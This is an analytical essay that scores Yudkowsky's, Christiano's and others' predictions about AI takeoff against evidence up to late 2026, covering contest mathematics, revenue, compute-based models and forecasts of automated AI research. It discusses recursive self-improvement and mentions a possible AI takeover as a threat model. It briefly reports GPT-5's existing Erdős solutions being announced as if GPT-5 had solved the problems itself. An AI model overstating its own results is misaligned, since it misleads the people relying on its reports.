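The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of being capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first said 4 per cent, then raised his estimate to 8 per cent after looking through past exam papers and noticing that four correct answers sometimes earn gold.

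Christiano set out the terms of the bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and work within the contestants' time limits. The deadline later caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he wanted to settle the bet based on whether the AI existed before the contest.

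Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that some results would generate hype but reveal little, because earlier systems had already set a high baseline. OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reported the same score, solving five of the six problems. According to a commenter on the original bet, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

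Christiano had calculated in advance how much credit a win would earn. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16 per cent, twice Christiano's 8 per cent, so he earned one bit. If this bet were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but on his stated figure he also thought gold unlikely, and one commenter had given it a higher probability, 30 per cent.

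Christiano did better on a second prediction. He gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 algebra. Under this definition, the hardest problem in 2024 was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, and it took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, which neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved.

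The bet is weaker evidence about a general core than its fame suggests. Christiano pointed out that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He still promised to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to about 50 per cent if he lost, because a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than slow, smooth improvement from scaling. The case for that update is weaker because DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024, which gave anyone following the scores a year's warning.

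OpenAI's model relied on general-purpose training rather than a collection of special-purpose solvers, so one objection to the bet turned out not to matter. A former jury member for a similar contest had warned that such solvers could win gold in an easy year. In 2015, for example, a program could have passed with methods for geometry and standard equations, even if it could not solve the hardest combinatorics problems. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a three-person team that spent two months applying general-purpose reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to check. The model's response to problem 6 was that it could not solve it. The team was describing its own work on an investor's site, but outsiders can at least read the written proofs.

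### What happened when developers stacked more layers

Yudkowsky was wrong about how soon scaling would stop improving models. When he heard that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, he guessed that adding layers had stopped improving output quality at about GPT-3's level. He said it would be "unnerving" if OpenAI had found another way to use much more computing power. GPT-4 took roughly 60 times as much computation to train as GPT-3 and was far better at almost everything.

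His doubt about reaching human level by scaling alone is harder to judge. The estimate he rejected assumed 10^16 operations for each of 10^13 training steps, or 10^29 in total, about 5,000 times the amount used to train GPT-4. Developers have since trained models on more than 10 trillion tokens, but nobody has published a model of that kind with 300 trillion parameters.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a smaller test of the same idea. OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pretraining, without the reinforcement learning that produces long chains of reasoning. In OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest for strong school pupils, GPT-4o scored 9 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored 37 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a cheaper model that did have this training, scored 87 per cent.

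These results partly support both men. The rise from 9 to 37 per cent fits Christiano's expectation that bigger models would keep improving. He had also allowed for a change in the training objective and for simple ways of spending more computation on each answer, both of which reasoning models use. But Yudkowsky was right that making models bigger would not, by itself, produce the largest gains at a practical cost.

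Christiano's prediction about the size of new ideas did worse. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation improved results more than spending four times as much on computation. He expected such jumps to shrink as the field grew, and was already uncomfortable that the transformer had apparently helped translation as much as 10 to 100 times more computation would have. Judging by the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4.5, reasoning training probably helped in mathematics more than four times the computation would have. He could reply that the ingredients were known and that OpenAI was a large part of the industry, whereas he was most worried about small teams with a single new idea.

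He also thought that within five years known techniques would produce "crappy versions" of theorem proving, learning to learn and automated research, all below human level. That was too cautious for contest mathematics and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It still seems about right for research, where AI systems now do much of the work but people choose the direction and often have to step in.

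The reasoning models are consistent with both a core that is forming gradually and one that is still missing. Reinforcement learning could have been the change Yudkowsky expected, a routine step in the smooth progress Christiano expected, or, as Byrnes would argue, an improvement to a method that will never produce such a core.

### From contest problems to new mathematics

Contest problems have known solutions, and schoolchildren can solve them in an afternoon. Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath Tier 4 to be much harder, with problems that could take specialists weeks. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems when the set came out in July 2025.

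In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43, a score of 97.6 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The corrections could explain only part of the rise. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch AI withheld some.

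Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that its writer already knows and a computer can check. Open problems are a better test of whether AI can find something new. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom objected that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful, but most readers had thought it solved the problems itself.

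A Google DeepMind team made a more careful attempt in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). It ran a system based on Gemini on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, then had mathematicians check the promising answers. The team resolved 13 problems, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five got solutions that seemed to be new. The team thought these problems had stayed open mainly because few people had looked at them. Results like this should be reported with the number of problems attempted, because solving five of 700 shows a very different ability from solving five of six.

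On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a special class of objects, and a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie.

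Nobody can referee 722 papers in a day, so by 7 October the Lean proofs were the main evidence that any of them were correct. A Lean proof rules out a gap in the argument, provided that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. It doesn't show whether the theorem is new or important. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and the Hodge proof did not follow the company's standard procedure.

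The result about zeros excludes them from part of the plane, which falls well short of proving the Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros of a certain kind lie on one line. In 2021 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the hypothesis before world output grew by 7 per cent a year for a sustained period. Yudkowsky gave 40 to 65 per cent, depending on how soon AGI came, that a machine would prove it before the end of the world. These are different events, and neither has happened. An early proof would favour Yudkowsky slightly, since he treated such a proof as largely unconnected to economic growth. But Christiano did not find the idea very surprising either, because he thought a fairly obvious approach to formal mathematics seemed to be working.

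### Three explanations for the success in mathematics

Ngo guessed that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. AI succeeded at mathematics before it had comparable success in science, which supports both views. Whether AI does mathematics shallowly is a separate question, and there are three plausible accounts.

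One explanation is that most mathematics doesn't require a general algorithmic core. A model that knows thousands of techniques, from far more papers than any person has read, can often find one that fits. The Erdős results support this most directly, since many of the answers came from existing papers and the new answers were to problems that had been neglected. Byrnes's observation that experts can usually follow an AI's new proof quickly, using concepts they already have, also supports it. If an AI wrote a paper introducing a fruitful new concept that took specialists months to learn, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

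The second possibility is that a core formed during training. OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote long arguments without a formal checker, and Wei said the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The model's admission about problem 6 suggests some ability to judge its own work, which any general method of reasoning would need. Astra's quick learning in ARC-AGI-3 also fits this explanation. But a core should help just as much in subjects unlike mathematics, and there is much less evidence that it does. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of open-ended AI research, the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected their results.

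The third is that search with a reliable checker replaces depth. A model that writes a correct proof once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce one within 5,000, and Lean can pick it out. Without a checker, the model would have to identify the correct proof among thousands of incorrect ones. This could explain many of the formal results, especially if OpenAI's model made very many attempts for each manuscript.

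This explanation fits the Olympiad less well, because the model had no outside checker during the exam. But the checking could have happened during training, and the model might have used in the exam what it learned through reinforcement learning from millions of checked attempts. The OpenAI team said it worked on hard-to-check tasks, which counts against this possibility, but the team has published too little about the training to rule it out.

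The first and third accounts together seem to fit the record best, because AI has advanced fastest where it has plenty of written knowledge and can practise easily. The circuits inside small networks offer some support too, since practice produced exact methods that worked only for one kind of sum. A general core is still possible. Researchers could look for one by repeating the accounting test with a new branch of mathematics in place of the invented accounting system and graduate students in place of the clerks. They could fix the number of attempts per problem to limit the role of search.

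### Science papers and claimed discoveries

Yudkowsky's statement about GPT-5 described a system with the same architecture as GPT-3 but more layers and more training. The real GPT-5, released in August 2025, was also trained to reason by reinforcement learning, so strictly speaking it did not test his statement. On a looser reading, he was mostly right about the papers and too confident about the system's usefulness. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by a team from OpenAI and several universities, describes GPT-5's contributions to research in physics, biology and other fields, including four new mathematical results that the human authors verified. People chose the questions, caught the mistakes and wrote most of the paper.

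Acceptance by a journal or conference would not settle the matter for Yudkowsky. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo noticed that Yudkowsky's low opinion of peer review left room for narrow systems to write well-reviewed papers. Yudkowsky pointed to a program by three MIT students that had produced nonsense good enough to fool a conference. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference, and the reviewers scored one of them, which reported a negative result, above the threshold for acceptance. That is an advance on generated nonsense, but a workshop has a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference.

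In September 2026, Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported the best-known claim of a discovery in natural science. The New York Times then published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The dispute is more about who had the important idea than about whether the enzyme system exists. If Claude proposed a mechanism that the Copenhagen group had not considered, that would be some evidence of the deeper steps Yudkowsky thought science required. If the group's findings already contained the main idea, Claude mostly helped to connect them. A dated record of what the researchers told Claude, and what it proposed before and after, could show which happened. Until such a record is public, the case does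 little to help decide between the hypotheses.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer success. Its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, although it isn't regarded as a general reasoner. This bears out both Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AlphaFold lacked the machinery to invent new concepts or do anything with them. Ngo found that fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever ways of using narrow systems.

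One part of Yudkowsky's position is too flexible to score without looking inside a model. He suspected that in any system that could do real science, shallow learning would have added up to something deep. If a system failed at science, that would confirm that shallow learning cannot do it, and if it succeeded, that would suggest that its learning had become deep.

### How much revenue should have come first

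In a comment from early 2023, Christiano framed the disagreement about takeoff in terms of AI revenue. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. The fast view implies a smaller amount, but its supporters rarely give a figure. He suggested spreading their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, so that each tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff would rule out a sixth of the original probability.

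He expected about $1 billion of revenue in 2023, which is a third of the way along the scale. That outcome had a two-thirds chance under the fast view and was certain under the slow view, so the odds should move towards the slow view by a factor of 1.5. He complained that supporters of a fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, were not acknowledging this.

Byrnes replied that his theory made no such prediction. He compared it to conservation of energy, which is not faulted for failing to predict the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary software could earn a billion dollars from language, since translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed has to include a claim about earlier systems. He argued that if language models transform the world before a brain-like AI arrives, takeoff was slow, whatever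 the later system can do.

How far the odds have moved since then depends on where the fast view put its probability:

| Yearly revenue without a takeoff | Shift if the range is $10 million to $10 trillion | Shift if the range is $100 billion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 times | None |
| $100 billion | 3 times | None |
| $135 billion | 3.2 times | 1.07 times |
| $1 trillion | 6 times | 2 times |

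The $135 billion is roughly the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. On Christiano's assumption, someone who began with even odds should now give the fast view a probability of about 24 per cent. Someone who had always expected language models to become a large industry and then level off should barely have changed their estimate.

Christiano had the stronger argument about method, because actual revenue can't support a forecast that fits any amount of revenue. But Christiano came up with the even spread himself, and Byrnes had good reason to reject it as a summary of what he believed. Revenue near $1 trillion a year would be harder for Byrnes to dismiss, since he expected language models mainly to assist skilled people rather than replace them.

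### Where each of them stands

Ngo made the fewest numerical forecasts and has the fewest clear errors. He expected that, before AGI arrived, AI systems would be better at research than a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that systems without much general intelligence could not be trained to that level. Today's models are far above it in mathematics and programming. If they still lack a core, as Byrnes maintains, Ngo was right and Yudkowsky was wrong. Yudkowsky can avoid this conclusion only by granting that the models have acquired a good deal of general intelligence, which would bring his view closer to Christiano's.

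Yudkowsky won the Olympiad bet and was right to expect more large innovations. He also predicted that AI would pass through the human range faster in each new field, and in mathematics it went from a silver-medal score to new theorems in about two years. However, he had warned that Christiano could derive the same prediction from a trend. World output has stayed close to its earlier path, as Yudkowsky expected, but Christiano did not expect a boom by now either. Yudkowsky was wrong that scaling had stalled at GPT-3. He also expected firms to be slow to turn prototypes into products, which fits cars much better than software.

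Christiano was right that language models would keep improving and attract enormous investment. Yudkowsky had said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would look a little more like Christiano's world than his own. The largest technology companies now each plan to spend well over that in a year, although their data centres also serve customers. In Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said it would count against his view if AI became good enough to replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small, but that investment has not stayed small.

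Apart from his prediction about the Olympiad, his prediction about the order of events looks weakest. He did not expect automated researchers that could do the machine learning experiments of 2020 without human input to arrive before world output had doubled in a four-year period. Agents can now run many such experiments, and output is nowhere near doubling that fast. He may still be right if a "researcher" must also decide which experiments are worth doing.

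## Estimating which comes first

One can model the dispute over which comes first as a race. AI revenue grows steadily towards some threshold, while someone may discover a general core at any time. The illustrative model below uses assumed inputs and is useful mainly for showing which of them matter most.

### A race between revenue and discovery

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per year that somebody finds a core, given that nobody has found one yet. If h stays constant, the chance that T years pass without a discovery is exp(−hT), the same formula as for the decay of a radioactive atom. If narrow systems need T years to reach the threshold, the chance that the core comes first is therefore

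1 − exp(−hT).

Suppose the threshold is a tenth of world output, or about $12 trillion a year. OpenAI's reported run rate was near $70 billion in September 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized. Their combined revenue of nearly $140 billion would have to grow about 85-fold to reach the threshold. That would take 4.0 years (ln 85 ÷ ln 3) if revenue triples every year, or 6.4 years if it doubles.

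A constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year gives even odds of a discovery within 14 years, close to the middle of Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years. The table also includes the lower threshold of 1 per cent of world output.

| Threshold | Revenue each year | Years needed | Core first, h = 5% | Core first, h doubles yearly from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of world output | Triples | 4.0 | 18% | 67% |
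| 10% of world output | Doubles | 6.4 | 27% | Over 99% |
| 1% of world output | Triples | 1.9 | 9% | 19% |
| 1% of world output | Doubles | 3.1 | 14% | 42% |

In the last column, AI-assisted research doubles the hazard rate every year, and the formula becomes 1 − exp(−h(2^T − 1)/ln 2), where h is the starting rate. This assumption matters more than the starting rate. Starting from 1 per cent instead of 5, with the same yearly doubling, still gives 20 per cent for the first row and 70 per cent for the second. A figure above 99 per cent is a reason to doubt that the doubling would continue uninterrupted for more than six years, because that would raise the hazard rate to 85 times its starting value.

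Some evidence supports one year of doubling. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

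But this measures how fast Anthropic improves the kind of model it already has. The hazard rate would double only if the same help also speeds up the search for a different method. Outsiders also can't judge whether the doubling will continue, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers.

Revenue is only a proxy for output, and it may not keep tripling every year. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. It expects growth to slow soon and uses a rate of five- to sevenfold a year for the leading company. If the whole industry's revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach a tenth of world output in 2.8 years. With a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the core would then have a 13 per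 cent chance of coming first.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that there is a core to find. Someone who thinks this is only 50% likely should halve every figure in the table. They should also become a little more sceptical with each year that passes without a discovery, so their hazard rate would gradually fall unless something else raised it.

It also treats the two technologies as independent, although narrow systems can affect h. Revenue from them funds chips and research staff, and the systems help with the research itself, which could raise h. They could also lower it, because a researcher with an odd idea about learning can earn far more by improving a product that already sells. Which effect is larger depends on how close the core is to what companies are already doing.

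Yudkowsky argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano that a trillion dollars could go into AI research while the decisive system was "a weird prototype off to one side". He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aircraft owed little to the money the world was spending on travelling machines, and that the first atomic pile owed little to ordinary military research. He took Christiano's view to imply that nobody could spend $1 billion on the right path before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano answered that if a prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first.

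Christiano's answer works for systems on the same line of development. It works less well for an approach that few people have tried. New companies have raised about $1 billion each to look for other methods, which suggests that an approach could receive a large investment with little earlier work behind it. If Yudkowsky is right about where the core will be found, revenue from language models gives little reason to raise or lower the estimate of h.

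A core may also take time to affect the economy. If it needs two years to go from discovery to large effects, somebody would have to find it in the first two of the four years in the table's top row for it to transform the economy before narrow systems do. That lowers the chance from 18 per cent to 10. The delay could be much shorter if the core quickly became superintelligent, or much longer if it had to wait for factories and permits.

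### The gap between useful and general

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) took a different approach, which has no moment of discovery. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

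He measured the distance in *effective compute*, the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If new algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

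Effective compute grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending, and the three multiply. For example, if in one year algorithms get twice as good, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation and spending rises by a fifth, effective compute grows 3.1-fold. That is about half an order of magnitude, which is also Davidson's average for progress by people alone. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 4 ÷ 0.5, or eight, years to close.

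The gap is narrow if one general procedure, the core in the other arguments, underlies most of the remaining tasks. A model that can do 20 per cent of tasks then needs only a little more training to do the rest. The gap is wide if each remaining task needs its own rare skill, as in the quantization model. At the same speed, a gap of one order of magnitude would take two years to cross, and a gap of eight would take 16. In his simulations, some of the fastest transitions, lasting less than a year, happen when the gap is so narrow that a company can cross it just by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips.

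Davidson's full model adds more bottlenecks, which lengthen the eight years to about 12. It also lets AI speed up research on algorithms and chips as it automates more tasks, which brings the total down to about five. He then ran the model many times with different inputs:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Davidson's own judgment | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

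His own range is wider at both ends because he allowed for sudden jumps, which would shorten the transition, and for delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it. The model ignores both. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a gradual, continuous transition can be dangerously fast.

In this framework, large economic effects seem to come first almost by definition. Davidson estimated that automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output, roughly a tenth of the total at the time. But that is what AI could add if firms used it wherever it was profitable. If they took three years to do so, full automation would become possible before AI added that much in about half of his simulations. The world could then reach general AI without seeing a large effect from weaker systems, even though those systems existed and improved smoothly.

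Actual use is probably still far below the 20 per cent point. By Davidson's conversion, automating 1 per cent of cognitive tasks adds about $500 billion a year. Revenue of $140 billion corresponds to about 0.3 per cent of these tasks, or about 1 per cent if customers gain nearly four times what they pay.

Davidson assumed that developers would reach general AI by improving and scaling up existing methods, without a new algorithmic paradigm. He also counted many narrow systems working together as general AI, and thought his model suited that case better than a single general system. His results therefore show that the transition could be quick without a core of the kind Byrnes expects, but they aren't evidence for or against such a core.

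### Forecasting from the speed of programmers

The AI Futures Project built a similar model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Their preferred method starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028.

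The present level of uplift is hard to measure. An experiment by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, whereas Anthropic's employees reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder by only a year, because it adds two to three doublings. The estimate depends more on the doubling time. If it were ten months instead of five, the wait would double.

Two other methods, based on revenue and on METR's time horizons, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But he chose the inputs for all the methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured figures that fitted their existing views.

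This model has a setting, similar to Davidson's gap, that determines whether AI becomes able to do the various coding tasks at about the same time or can do most of them long before the rest. A core would make the first outcome more likely. Like Davidson's model, this one measures progress in effective compute and extrapolates from present systems, so it doesn't represent a separate discovery by a small group.

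### Christiano's shortening doubling times

Christiano had described the same feedback without a computer model in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He said that AI will at some point double the speed of AI research as a whole, after accounting for practical bottlenecks. The next doubling may take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. He later gave the doubling times as 12, 6 and 3 months.

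These intervals add up to 21 months. If each later one were half as long as the one before, the total would never exceed 24 months, no matter how many doublings followed. In reality, something would interrupt the sequence, such as the time it takes to build chips or run an experiment. But progress could still look ordinary for the first year and overwhelming by the end of the second, without a sudden jump.

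Christiano's argument depends mainly on where the sequence of doublings starts. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so the first doubling would take around a year. He asked why AI would suddenly take over when it was doubling in ability every ten seconds, since a system that doubled every month would have overtaken people earlier.

Yudkowsky thought a nuclear reactor was a better comparison. A reaction grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. After 10,000 generations, an average of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while an average of 1.001 turns each neutron into about 22,000. A tiny improvement in design can therefore turn a reactor that does almost nothing into one that runs away.

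The mathematics is correct, but how abrupt the change looks depends on the length of a generation. A generation of neutrons takes a fraction of a second, while an improvement to a language model often takes effect only after a new training run, which can last weeks or months. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Yudkowsky's comparison would fit better if an AI could improve itself without retraining, as a brain-like system that learned continuously might.

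METR's figure of 1.9 looks like the first doubling in Christiano's sequence, at least for one company and one measure of ability. If so, it came at an earlier economic stage than he expected. He imagined trillions of dollars of investment in AI research and development by the time of the takeoff, and guessed that AI revenue would "probably" be in the trillions too. The two leading laboratories now earn far less than that.

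### A core with no date of arrival

We can say which came first only if both have an identifiable arrival, and a core that forms gradually may never have one. In 2022 Cotra wrote that she did not expect a discontinuous jump in generality or depth of thought "from stumbling upon a deep core of intelligence". This surprised a reader, to whom the ability to automate AI development seemed a central example of such a core. She replied that coding models already did small parts of a machine learning researcher's work and that later models would do more and more complex parts. She thought the expansion might be quite rapid, but did not expect it to look like "not much going on until something snaps into place".

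Suppose she is right, and researchers measure how many corrected examples a model needs before it can handle an unfamiliar accounting system. A new clerk needs 10. The best model needs 300 in the first year, 100 in the second, 30 in the third and 10 in the fourth. Sales of AI products pass 1 per cent of world output in the third year. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about which came first, because some will say the core arrived when models matched the clerk and others will say that needing only 100 examples already showed a general ability to learn. A hazard rate has no meaning for them because there was no event.

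In that case it would be more useful to ask how large the economic effects were when models reached each level of learning speed. The answer would also show how much warning people had, which is the main reason the order matters. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same learning test on each new generation of models, and nobody has a long series of such results.

METR's observations at Anthropic fit Cotra's description fairly well. Human researchers were still in control, and most of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express. Employees with access to the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. But the company as a whole was progressing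 about twice as fast. Employees probably exaggerated somewhat, and some of the difference must come from work that the model does not speed up.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Cotra, who now works at METR, took a stronger view of the same report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that Anthropic seems already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.)

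This is evidence that automated research is arriving in stages, inside systems people already pay for. It is weaker evidence that those systems are developing a general algorithmic core, because a collection of good engineering skills could produce the same acceleration.

### Current forecasts

METR's report led several forecasters to expect general AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even the most aggressive version of these forecasters' model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large by November.

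They now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The simpler extrapolations give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the present acceleration, gives a median of February 2027. Another method, a small model of Davidson's, puts superintelligence about a year away if better software can sustain the acceleration without more chips.

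These forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report. Since one report can change his forecast that much, disappointing scores over the next year could reverse the change.

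Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting. He notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot. He also reports that Christiano, long the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's sequence of doublings always allowed for this, but he now thinks it is nearer.

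Other forecasts, made before METR's report, give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

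In late July, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, a system has to pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A separate question about "weakly general AI", with easier tests and no robotics, had a median of August 2028.

One can convert each forecast into a hazard rate and use it in the model of the race, with four years for narrow systems to reach a tenth of world output:

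| Forecast | Stated or implied chance | Hazard rate per year | General AI within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 40% by 2050 | 2% | 8% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 50% by October 2032 | 11% | 36% |
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | About 50% by the end of 2027 | 61% | 91% |

The conversion is rough because none of these forecasters thinks the hazard rate is constant and each uses a different definition. The 50 per cent in the last row is the middle of a range. The forecasts also cover general AI reached by any method. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus leave open whether it needs a new paradigm, while the AI Futures Project mostly extrapolates from present methods. None of the three estimates the chance that somebody finds a core of the kind Byrnes describes, though a Superhuman AI Researcher would presumably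 make that more likely.

If the AI Futures Project is right, general AI could arrive before large economic effects even without a new paradigm. If revenue tripled every year, it would grow about 3.5-fold from November 2026 to the end of 2027, to roughly $490 billion, or 0.4 per cent of world output. It would have to grow about sevenfold a year to reach 1 per cent by then. General AI would then come first, as Yudkowsky expected, but from the most heavily funded part of the industry. In 2021 he called that imaginable, though less like the history of technology he knew.
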